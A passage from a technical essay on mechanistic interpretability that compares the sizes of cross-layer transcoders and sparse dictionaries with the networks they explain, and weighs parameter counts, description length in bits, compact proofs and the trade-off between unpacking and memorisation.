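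For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and d = 1,152, the CLTs have 4.4 and 8.8 billion parameters if the widths are totals spread evenly over the layers. That is about 4 and 9 times as many as the model has. If the widths are per layer, the CLTs have 114 and 228 billion. The shape of one encoder matrix in the released files would show which reading is correct. Even if the widths are totals, 4.4 billion may be a little low, because early latents have the most decoder vectors and early layers may have more than an equal share of the latents. McDougall and colleagues selected latents from the earliest layers first, then skipped latents in later layers that closely resembled those already selected.

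Zhuo and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating the width per layer. Their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base has 32,768 latents on each of 36 layers. With d = 4,096, it has 94.2 billion parameters, about 12 times as many as the model, although its expansion factor is only 8. Draye and colleagues' CLT for GPT-2 small has an expansion factor of 32 but is not much larger relative to its network, because GPT-2 small has a third as many layers as Qwen3-8B-Base.

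### Sizes derived from training costs

Readers can also estimate a dictionary's size from its published training compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the corrections to the weights. Kaplan and colleagues used this rule for language models. The rule applies to a CLT if the software multiplies by every weight, including those of inactive latents.

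Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training CLTs for two Gemma 2 models. For the 2B model, they put a run with 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens at 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations. For the 9B model, a run with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens would take 6.9 × 10²¹. The implied sizes are

2B: 3.8 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 10⁹) = 63 billion parameters

9B: 6.9 × 10²¹ / (6 × 3 × 10⁹) = 383 billion parameters

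The direct count uses the total number of latents and the dimensions of the models, which are 26 layers with d = 2,304 and 42 layers with d = 3,584:

2B: 2 million × 2,304 × 29/2 = 67 billion parameters

9B: 5 million × 3,584 × 45/2 = 403 billion parameters

All four figures are derived from the operations, latents and tokens, since Ameisen and colleagues give only those. The two methods agree to within about 5%, which is as close as can be expected from rounded inputs. They also confirm that "2M" and "5M" are totals across all layers.

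By direct count, the CLTs would be about 26 times as large as the 2B model and 45 times as large as the 9B model. Both CLTs have an expansion factor of about 33, so the ratio is higher for the 9B model mainly because it has more layers. The estimated training time rises from 210 to 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU because the larger CLT has about six times as many parameters and would be trained on three times as many tokens.

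Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT, with 30 million latents, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but there is too little public information to calculate such a ratio for it. As with Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic has not disclosed the model's activation dimension or parameter count. It has also not disclosed the number of layers, which affects the size of a CLT. The training run used about 16 billion tokens, but a calculation from training compute would also need the number of operations. In a network with the layers and dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 30 million latents would need 2.4 trillion parameters. This figure indicates only the order of magnitude, since no public information connects Haiku to those dimensions.

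| Network and CLT | Latents per layer | E | CLT parameters | In proportion to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Draye and colleagues | 24,576 | 32 | 1.7 billion | 14 times |
| GPT-2 small, Goodfire | 49,152 | 64 | 3.4 billion | 27 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B, "524k" | 32,768 | 16 | 10.2 billion | 8 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Draye and colleagues | 65,536 | 32 | 20.4 billion | 16 times |
| Gemma 3 1B, "256k", if a total | about 10,000 | 9 | 4.4 billion | 4 times |
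| Gemma 2 2B, "426k" | 16,384 | 7 | 14.2 billion | 5.5 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, "2.5M", if a total | about 96,000 | 42 | 84 billion | 32 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Zhuo and colleagues | 32,768 | 8 | 94 billion | 12 times |
| Gemma 2 2B, cost estimate only | about 77,000 | 33 | 67 billion | 26 times |
| Gemma 2 9B, cost estimate only | about 119,000 | 33 | 403 billion | 45 times |

### The size of the replacement model

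A replacement model keeps the original network's embeddings as well as its attention, and takes only the MLPs' outputs from the CLT, so its size is

network − MLPs + CLT

Replacing GPT-2 small's MLPs with Draye and colleagues' CLT gives a replacement model with 124.4 − 56.6 + 1,698.7 = 1,766.5 million parameters. This is 14.2 times as many as the original network has, and the CLT accounts for 96% of them. A replacement model that uses single-layer transcoders can be smaller than the original. With the 16k transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, the same calculation gives 27.0 − 21.5 + 10.9 = 16.4 billion parameters, about 0.6 times as many as the language model has.

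The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't explain the parts of the original network that the replacement model keeps unchanged. These include attention, which has a third of the block parameters in GPT-2 small, so the CLT's size is the size of an explanation of the MLPs only.

A replacement model does not always reproduce the network's output, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. It adds an error vector, the true MLP output minus the CLT's reconstruction, to the reconstruction at every layer and token. It also fixes the attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones) and the normalization denominators at the values they had in the original network. These changes make the local model's output match the network's exactly.

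The error vectors and attention patterns added to the local replacement model are data about one prompt, not learned parameters. In GPT-2 small, the error vectors need 12 × 768, or 9,216, numbers per token, which makes 0.92 million for a prompt of 100 tokens. The attention patterns need another 0.73 million, because each of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers has one number for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token. Together they are about 0.1% of the size of the CLT. But the local model is valid only for that prompt, and the error vectors for about 184,000 tokens would take as many numbers as the entire CLT.

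Finding the error vectors also requires the true MLP outputs, so analysing new prompts means keeping the MLPs that the replacement model leaves out. In the GPT-2 example, this involves storing the whole network plus the CLT, a total of 1.82 billion parameters, or 14.7 times as many as the network alone. The general replacement model doesn't need the MLPs.

The local replacement model can also be viewed as a very large network in which latents connect directly to one another, with a weight for every connection. These weights do not add to the parameter count because the software calculates each one from the decoder vectors of one latent, the encoder vector of the other and the fixed attention between them.

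### What sharding and sparse kernels save

The size of CLTs causes problems mainly during training, when memory has to hold more than the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Lindsey and colleagues found that the weights can be stored in 16 bits, but recommend 32 bits for the averages because training otherwise becomes unstable. At these precisions, the 20.4 billion parameters of the Llama CLT would need 41 gigabytes for weights and 163 gigabytes for averages, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Lindsey and colleagues had some success dropping one of the two averages and, in some cases, storing them in 8 bits.

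The main remedy is sharding, or splitting the dictionary across several GPUs. Draye and colleagues give each GPU a subset of the latents, with all their encoder and decoder vectors. Each GPU computes what its latents contribute to every layer's output, and the GPUs then sum the results. This let them train the Llama CLT in under 18 hours on a single machine with eight H100s. McDougall and colleagues describe their sharding of the decoder weights across many devices as "extreme". Sharding doesn't reduce the number of parameters, and it adds communication between GPUs. In Ameisen and colleagues' set-up, a CLT uses L times as much network bandwidth per GPU as single-layer transcoders do.

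Arithmetic is easier to reduce, because most latents are inactive on any token and contribute nothing to the output. A sparse kernel is a GPU routine that looks up the decoder vectors of the active latents and skips the others. In Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the decoders have 89.4 billion weights, but only 360 of the 1.18 million latents are active on a token. If these are spread evenly over the layers, their decoder vectors have about 27 million weights. The encoders, with 4.8 billion weights, still have to run in full, because their output determines which latents are active. The multiplications per token therefore fall from about 94 billion to 4.9 billion, a factor of 19. Ameisen and colleagues estimate a possible saving of up to L/2, which is 18 for this model.

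The measured gain was smaller. On 128 GPUs, Zhuo and colleagues cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds, a speed-up of 2.9 times. They had also changed the sharding so that each GPU held a slice of the decoder's output dimensions instead of a subset of latents, and the GPUs exchanged only the active latents. Ameisen and colleagues had proposed this arrangement but not tried it. The new sharding made training 1.9 times as fast even without sparse arithmetic, so a large part of the gain came from moving less data. The parameter count stayed at 94 billion, because any latent may become active on the next token and its vectors have to be available. Zhuo and colleagues write that they did not go larger because the decoder grows with the square of the number of layers and training it takes too many resources.

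Sparse kernels are faster than ordinary multiplication only when few latents are active. Draye and colleagues found that this threshold rises from about 20 active latents at an expansion factor of 8 to about 100 at 32. Their library switches to sparse kernels automatically during training. The Llama CLT fell below 100 active latents a third of the way through training. A TopK function fixes the number of active latents in advance, so it doesn't require this monitoring.

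### Sharing decoders between layers

Reducing the parameter count itself requires a design in which the decoders for different layers are not independent. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these decoders are quite redundant. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* offers some evidence for this. It measures how much of each latent's decoder, by vector length, goes to later layers in the open CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B. In all the layers examined, latents whose encoder vectors resemble an original neuron's tend to write less to later layers. But each of their decoder vectors for later layers still has d parameters, however small the values are.

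The simplest scheme gives each latent one decoder vector and uses it for every layer. This reduces the size from mdL(L+3)/2 to about 2mdL, the same as for single-layer transcoders. For GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents per layer, the total falls from 2.26 billion to 0.60 billion. Lindsey and colleagues found that this version worked well only after they added learned offsets and scaling factors for each target layer, which add few parameters compared with full vectors. The decode clt library also offers shared decoders.

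Lindsey and colleagues also tested incremental CLTs, in which latent i has an encoder vector and a decoder vector in every layer. Its strength at a given layer is the sum of what its encoders have detected there and in all earlier layers. Something detected in layer 2 therefore continues to affect layers 3, 4 and so on, but through those layers' own decoder vectors. The design again has 2mdL parameters and needs no more arithmetic than single-layer transcoders.

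Lindsey and colleagues used the saved parameters to widen the incremental CLT. On GPT-2 small, they gave it 98,304 latents per layer, three times as many as the ordinary CLT, for a total of 1.8 billion parameters. It performed about as well as single-layer transcoders of similar size, and with a skip connection it came close to ordinary CLTs. The version with one decoder vector per latent did no better than the incremental one. These results don't establish that the full set of decoders is necessary, because they come from one small network and Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating them.

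Other proposals remain untested on CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest giving each latent a single decoder vector and adapting it to each later layer with a matrix shared by all latents. Each matrix has d² parameters, regardless of the number of latents. With one matrix for each pair of different layers, the 2-million-latent CLT for Gemma 2 2B would have 11 billion parameters instead of 67 billion, with 9.2 billion in its encoders and decoders and 1.7 billion in 325 shared matrices. Lindsey and colleagues raise the possibility of limiting how many layers a latent can write to. If each latent in the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT wrote only to its own layer and the next four, the total would fall from 94 billion to 28 billion parameters, and it would grow in proportion to depth rather than to the square of depth.

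*fmxcoders* (2026) takes a related approach to crosscoders, dictionaries whose latents can represent one feature across the activations of several layers. An ordinary crosscoder has as many parameters as a set of SAEs with one per layer, and it learns each layer's weights independently. The paper replaces these weights with products of smaller arrays that all the layers share. A crosscoder's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of layers, while a CLT's grows faster, so the same method could save more parameters in a CLT if its decoders are similar enough to be compressed this way.

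## From parameter counts to description length in bits

A parameter can take up 32 bits or 4, and one set of parameters may largely duplicate another. Any claim that an explanation compresses something therefore needs a finer unit than the parameter, and the usual choice is the bit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle gives a way to count bits and to choose between explanations by their length. It starts from the observation that any regularity in a set of data makes a shorter description of the data possible. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its simplest version, the two-part code, which picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

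L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D given H.

One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern. Writing it out in full takes 10,000 bits. A sender can shorten this by first stating the number of 1s, which takes 14 bits. An efficient code then uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p, so each 1 takes 2.32 bits and each 0 takes 0.32. The total is about 7,230 bits.

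A more elaborate hypothesis increases L(H) and usually decreases L(D|H). A polynomial with as many coefficients as data points can pass through every point, leaving no errors to describe, but its coefficients take as much space as the data did. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors. The sum of the two lengths is smallest somewhere in between. For a dictionary, the number of parameters affects L(H), but one must still decide what counts as the data.

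### Activations as the data

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a network's activations as data that a sender must transmit to a receiver to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, then the active latents for each token, and the receiver uses both to rebuild the activations.

The description length leaves out the encoder, because the receiver never has to turn activations into latents. Of an SAE's 2dm weights, only the dm in the decoder count. Leaving out the encoders would make less difference for a CLT, because in a 12-layer network 87% of its weights are in the decoders.

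If the two sides have agreed on the number of latents, m, and on B bits for each strength, the cost of one token is at most

L0 × (B + log₂ m)

Each active latent needs B bits for its strength and log₂ m bits to identify it among the m latents. Inactive latents need no bits. This total is an upper limit because some latents are active more often than others, and an efficient code uses shorter labels for the common ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore rounded the strengths in their experiment and calculated the entropy of each latent's distribution, which is the average length under the best such code.

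The decoder takes the same number of bits to send however many tokens are transmitted, so Ayonrinde and colleagues assume a large dataset and leave the decoder out of the total. The dictionary's width, m, then affects the description length only through log₂ m, so doubling the number of latents adds one bit per active latent.

### The search for the best width

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of various widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, not on a network's activations. They compared SAEs that reached the same reconstruction error. In narrow dictionaries with many active latents, most of the bits encoded strengths, and the latents represented small fragments of digits. In very wide dictionaries with few active latents, a larger share of the bits encoded labels, and the latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description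 came from an intermediate width, where the latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Minimizing L0 alone would have favoured the widest dictionaries.

Leaving out the decoder is harder to justify here than for a language model, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. A decoder with 1,000 latents and 784 weights per latent, one for each pixel, would take 12.5 million bits at 16 bits a weight, or about 209 bits per image. Counting those bits would make the best dictionary narrower.

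Ayonrinde and colleagues did no such search for language models. They calculated the description length for one existing SAE, which Bloom released in 2024 for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. With about 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits for each active latent's strength, describing a token's activation takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 bits for the raw activation vector at the same precision.

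They also considered an extreme dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and calculated that it needs 13,993 bits per token. They got this figure by multiplying the label's 1,999 bits by the 7 bits for the strength, but their own formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006. With this correction, the SAE still has a shorter code than the extreme dictionary, but the extreme dictionary now has a shorter code than the raw vector. Neither calculation shows whether 25,000 latents is better than 12,000 or 100,000.

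Description length can also rank dictionaries differently than L0 does. Suppose latents A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, independently. A wider dictionary could add a third latent for tokens with both properties and reserve the original two for tokens with only one. The average number of active latents per token falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but by Ayonrinde and colleagues' method, specifying which latents are active takes 0.95 bits per token instead of 0.94. If the two properties instead occur together on 8% of tokens, adding the third latent reduces the description from 0.94 to 0.69 bits per token. Splitting latents this way therefore shortens the description only when the combination is common enough.

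Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, credit the switch from sparsity to description length with solving three problems of SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of width, and explanations that are not unique. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* illustrates the third problem with a Gemma Scope dictionary that allows several explanations of the same activations with equal L0 and equal error, and proposes choosing between them by description length. "Solving" is too strong for the first two problems, because the argument about splitting rests on a toy model and the evidence about width comes from images of digits.

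### The sum for one layer of GPT-2 small

The GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents makes a convenient example. Assume 32 active latents per token, 8 bits for every activation and strength, and 16 bits for every decoder weight:

Raw activation vector: 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits per token

Active latents: 32 × (8 + 14.6) = 723 bits per token

Decoder: 768 × 24,576 × 16 = 302 million bits, once

The latents save 5,421 bits per token, which offsets the decoder's 302 million bits after about 56,000 tokens. Dictionaries are typically trained on much more text than this. Goodfire, for example, used 500 million tokens to train a dictionary of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B. Over that many tokens, the GPT-2 decoder would add 0.6 bits per token, which supports leaving it out of the description length when the data come from a language model.

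A code that ignores the order of the 32 labels, which the receiver doesn't need, would cut the 723 bits by 118. Doubling the dictionary's width would add 32 bits per token, but the wider dictionary would offset that if it needed about 31 active latents instead of 32. Its decoder would also take another 302 million bits.

The sum leaves out reconstruction error. A full two-part code would include the difference between the true vector and the reconstruction, which takes many bits to encode. Ayonrinde and colleagues call their own comparison slightly unfair because Bloom's SAE explains 93% of the variance while the raw vector is exact. As a rough estimate, if 7% of the variance remains, the errors are spread about a quarter as widely as the original numbers, since √0.07 is 0.26. Recording each error to the same precision would take about 2 bits fewer than the original 7, or about 3,900 bits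 per token in all. That brings the total for Bloom's SAE to about 5,300 bits, hardly less than the 5,376 for the raw vector.

This estimate assumes that the errors are spread evenly over the 768 numbers and have no shorter encoding. Even so, it suggests that nearly all of the saving comes from tolerating the error. An SAE is a lossy compressor, like JPEG, so a figure for its compression means little without the error.

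### A shorter record is not a smaller network

In this example, the dictionary compresses a record of activations, not the network. A receiver that already has GPT-2 small's weights needs only the text to reproduce the same activations, and each token takes at most 16 bits to identify from a vocabulary of 50,257.

Sending the network and the text is therefore a third way to send the activations. At 16 bits each, the network's 124.4 million parameters take 1.99 billion bits.

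| What the sender transmits | Cost once | Cost per token | Total for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors for one layer | none | 6,144 bits | 61.4 billion bits |
| Decoder and active latents | 302 million bits | 723 bits | 7.5 billion bits |
| Network and text | 1.99 billion bits | 16 bits | 2.2 billion bits |

From about 2.4 million tokens onwards, sending the network takes fewer bits than sending the decoder and latents. It also gives the receiver the exact activations for this layer and every other layer. If the receiver wants all 12 layers, sending the network takes fewer bits from the first token, because the 12 decoders alone take 3.6 billion bits. The receiver has to run the network to get the activations, but description length doesn't include that computation.

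In practice, anyone who uses a dictionary already has the network, since the dictionary's encoder needs the network's activations. The sender and receiver are a way to measure how simply the latents describe those activations. A wide dictionary can do well on this measure even if it is many times larger than the network, because its size is counted once and divided by the number of tokens.

A dictionary compresses the network only if it can replace some of the network's weights with fewer weights. An SAE can't do this, because it performs none of the network's computation. A transcoder can replace an MLP, but the receiver then has to compute the latents, so the encoder's weights count toward the description length too. At 16 bits a weight, a transcoder with 24,576 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small takes 604 million bits, eight times the 75.5 million bits of the MLP it replaces. Encoding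 more text doesn't reduce the difference, because both compute their outputs from the same input and neither saves any bits per token.

The parameter ratios for transcoders and CLTs are thus relevant to compressing the network, while the 56,000-token calculation is relevant to compressing activations. Blier and Ollivier (2018) make a similar distinction in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. They study how well a network helps to encode data, and treat compressing networks for small devices as a different problem. Researchers disagree about which kind of compression an explanation should achieve. Attribution-based parameter decomposition also draws on description length, but splits up the network's weights instead of its activations.

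### Why a parameter count is only an upper bound

Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter gives the length of one possible code, but there may be much shorter ones. Blier and Ollivier measured how much code lengths can differ, using networks that classify the MNIST digits. Without any model, the labels of the 60,000 training images take 199,000 bits. A two-part code that sends a network's weights at 32 bits each takes more than 8.6 million bits, which makes the network look like a very poor description of the labels. With published methods for shrinking networks, the weights still took about 400,000 bits, twice as many as the labels take without a model. A code that never sends the weights took 4,100 bits in total. These figures do not all come from the same network, but the network with the shortest code was also the most accurate, at 99.5% on new images.

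Excess numerical precision is the simplest source of unnecessary bits. Goodfire found that 16-bit weights worked as well as 32-bit weights throughout its tests on the Gemma dictionary, so counting 32 bits per weight would have doubled the description length unnecessarily. Ayonrinde and colleagues lower the precision of the latents' activations until the loss exceeds the agreed tolerance. The same procedure would work for decoder weights, though the figure of 302 million bits in the GPT-2 example assumes 16 bits per weight.

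Redundancy also allows a shorter code. If a CLT latent writes in the same direction at two layers but more strongly at one, its second decoder vector has 768 parameters and takes 12,288 bits at 16 bits each. A code that uses the similarity can replace that vector with a single 16-bit scaling factor. Lindsey and colleagues' experiments with shared decoders don't show how many bits such a code would need for an existing CLT.

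The largest saving comes from not sending the dictionary at all. If the receiver already has the network and the text, the sender could transmit just the training program, its settings and the random seed. The receiver would run the network on the text to get the activations, then train a dictionary on them. This dictionary would be identical to the sender's if both computers did the arithmetic in exactly the same way. A megabyte of code is 8 million bits, compared with 604 million for the encoder and decoder matrices.

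An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. As Grünwald explains, no program can calculate this length for every object, so in practice one can find shorter programs but not prove that any of them is the shortest. The retraining program is also useless to a receiver who lacks the network, and the activation code was designed for such a receiver. A receiver who can retrain the dictionary doesn't need it to obtain the activations.

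Blier and Ollivier's 4,100-bit code, a prequential code, uses the same idea when the receiver lacks part of the data. The sender and receiver start with the same images and training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes a first batch of labels without a trained network, which takes many bits. Both sides then train a network on these labels and use it to encode and decode the next batch, which takes fewer bits because the predictions have improved. They repeat this until the sender has sent all the labels. The receiver then has the trained network too, although the sender never transmitted any weights.

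The usual way to try to isolate the network's part of this total is to subtract the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the fully trained network. The remainder is called the regret. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the total contains the network's description. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They show that the regret is, on average, at least as large as a description length for the trained parameters. This length assumes a code tailored to the parameters that the training procedure tends to produce, so it isn't the size of a weights file.

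*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction as a rough estimate for networks that predict tokens. The estimate requires only the loss curve of a finished training run, and it equals the area between that curve and the final network's loss on the same data. Neither result applies directly to an SAE, because an SAE leaves reconstruction error and so doesn't fit its data almost perfectly, and because its loss is a squared error, not the probability of an outcome. One would first have to choose a probability distribution for the errors, as Grünwald does when he adds random noise to a polynomial.

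The network's parameter count is an upper bound too. A ratio of two upper bounds doesn't limit the ratio of the true description lengths in either direction, so a CLT with 14 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small could contain more than 14 times as much information or much less. The result also depends on the choice of code. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another.

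Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it refers to, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. By these measures, the GPT-2 transcoder has 24,576 latents, takes up 604 million bits at 16 bits per weight, and has perhaps a few million bits of training code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe which measure to use as an open question for interpretability.

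### The length of a proof

Explanations can also be measured by how much work they save someone who wants a guarantee about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and, judging by its matrix sizes, 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starts, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

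A proof in this setting guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. A program calculates b from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overestimates the accuracy, whatever the weights are. Because the argument is short compared with the calculation, Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. This length is in operations rather than bits, but the proof still serves as a description of the network, because the better someone understands the network, the more cases the program can skip.

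Without any understanding of the network, the program has to run it on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues found that the network's attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest dominates, and that the head copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This allowed them to prove that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. They call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. An even shorter proof groups the smaller numbers together and checks parts of the computation separately, assuming that they combine in the worst possible way.

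| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the check of all inputs, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is a further 25 points lower. Gross and colleagues compared 102 strategies and found the same trade-off throughout. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were better for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

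The last column counts the free numbers needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure assumed in the proof is correct. Without an explanation, this takes a table of 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The sub-cubic proof leaves 2¹³, or about 8,200, which is close to the network's 8,320 parameters, though the figures are rounded to the nearest power of two. An explanation can therefore greatly shorten a proof and still leave about as many numbers to fill in as the network has weights.

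Unexplained error counts for much more in a proof than in the description length of activations. The GPT-2 calculation leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, whereas a proof must allow for every unexplained part of the network doing as much damage as it could. This worst-case assumption quickly becomes a problem when errors build up. Gross and colleagues could approximate the combined matrix that determines the attention with little error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that make it up, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one and the guarantee became worthless.

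They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors do not accumulate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who regard compact proofs as a gold standard for evaluating explanations, note that nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models. A replacement model would face the same difficulty at every layer, since each reconstruction error affects the input to later layers.

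## Can an explanation larger than the network count as compression?

A dictionary with many times as many parameters as its network is not a shorter way to write down the weights. Researchers who use such dictionaries argue that the network is itself compressed, so an account that unpacks it should be larger. They also argue that nobody reads the whole dictionary, only the few latents that are active on a given text.

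### The network as a packed version of something larger

Bricken and colleagues think of superposition as a "noisy simulation" of a much larger and sparser network. If they are right, the explanation should describe that larger network, with a latent for each of its units. The original network can be compared to a zip archive, which is shorter than the files inside it but which nobody can read. Extracting the files makes them longer without adding information.

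If a network simulates a larger, sparse one, we should expect an explanation of it to have more latents than the network has neurons, but not necessarily more parameters, because a sparse network can have many units and few connections. Suppose two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small each simulate 24,576 units, and each unit in the second layer depends on, say, 100 in the first. The simulated network would then have 2.5 million weights between the two layers, about half as many as one of GPT-2's real MLPs. A dictionary of that width has 37.7 million weights because it stores two full vectors of 768 numbers for every latent, one to read from the original network and one to write back to it. Much of a dictionary's size may therefore come from this format rather than from the complexity of what the network does.

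The argument also sets no upper limit. It would excuse a dictionary 10 times the size of the network as readily as one 1,000 times the size. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise the habit of widening SAEs without a clear justification as ad hoc. They want explanations to be hard to vary, which they define as sitting at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. A change that adds complexity is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than the complexity it adds. Whether a wider dictionary meets this condition depends on how one measures complexity. Doubling the number of latents roughly doubles the bits in the matrices, so by that measure the fit must improve a lot. If complexity is measured by the training program instead, doubling the latents changes only one setting, so the fit needs to improve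 by almost nothing.

### Telling unpacking from memorising

A dictionary with enough latents could also reduce its error by storing common cases individually, even if the network doesn't treat them separately. Bricken and colleagues ran several relevant experiments, all on one-layer transformers with 512 neurons.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of a trained network, which left the same weights in a meaningless order, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. The richer latents from the trained network must therefore reflect something it learned, and not just patterns in the text. But a dictionary could memorise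 cases from a trained network too, so this control can't settle the question.

Latents also affect the network's output, even though an SAE is trained only on activations, without any information about what the network later does with them. One latent in the study responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When the researchers set this latent to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held latents at a high value, the network generated text of the matching kind. A latent that had only picked up a coincidence in the data would be unlikely to have these effects.

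Bricken and colleagues also trained a second network from a different random start and compared the two networks' dictionaries. The median latent in the first had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second, versus 0.46 for neurons. This is decent evidence that the latents are reproducible, but weaker evidence of unpacking. The networks had the same architecture and training data, so two dictionaries that had memorised the same frequent phrases would also match.

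Memorisation does appear in the larger dictionaries. A sequence of latents activates in turn on the words "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appear in the licence notices of many open-source programs. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the network, since the phrase probably occurred many times in its training data. If they are right, a latent for one phrase correctly describes a network that has memorised the phrase. A narrow latent is a problem only if the network uses a more general mechanism for the same case.

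Whether a larger dictionary counts as compression is hard to judge when one latent splits into several. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A dictionary with 4,096 had three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 strings that decode to readable text. The split between letters and digits also matters for predicting the next token. Two digits in a row would have formed a single token, so a token with one digit is a sign that a non-digit comes next, and the digit latent lowers the predicted probability of more digits. In this case, the wider dictionary captured distinctions that the network uses.

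One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. To represent 100 common words in 100 subject areas, a compositional code needs 200 latents, one for each word and one for each subject, with two active at a time. A local code needs 10,000, one for each pairing, but only one is active at a time. Dictionary training rewards sparsity, so it can favour the local code even if the network uses the compositional one. Bricken and colleagues believe that the network itself uses local codes to some extent, but acknowledge that better training methods might find a more compositional set of latents.

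Ameisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve. They found none, and the latents appeared to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. At least part of the extra width therefore splits known features more finely.

A more direct test would measure how well the dictionary reconstructs new combinations of familiar features. A dictionary with separate latents for "the" and for physics can represent the pair even if the two never occurred together in its training data, whereas a dictionary with one latent per pairing would have no latent for it. If reconstruction is much worse for new combinations than for common ones, the dictionary has probably stored combinations individually.

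### Reading only what is active

The second defence is that a dictionary's large size doesn't matter to a reader, because only a tiny fraction of its latents are active on any one token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and an average of 88 were active on each token. For the CLT with 30 million latents on Haiku, the average was 235. In both cases, a reader can ignore all but about one latent in 100,000 on a given token.

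Even so, a lot is left to read. A prompt of ten tokens would have about 2,350 active latents in Haiku, which form up to 2.8 million pairs that might interact. Ameisen and colleagues draw the interactions as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node contributed to another. They then prune the graph, keeping only the nodes that most influence the output. With their usual settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

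The table shows how pruning changed the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph the reader can see. Reconstruction errors and pruned nodes both lower it.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the usual setting) | 55 | 0.70 |
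| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 236 nodes to 55 cuts the reading by about three quarters and lowers completeness by 0.17. The benefit of reading more nodes diminishes quickly. Adding 28 nodes to the first 27 raises completeness by 0.12, while adding 99 to the first 137 raises it by only 0.04.

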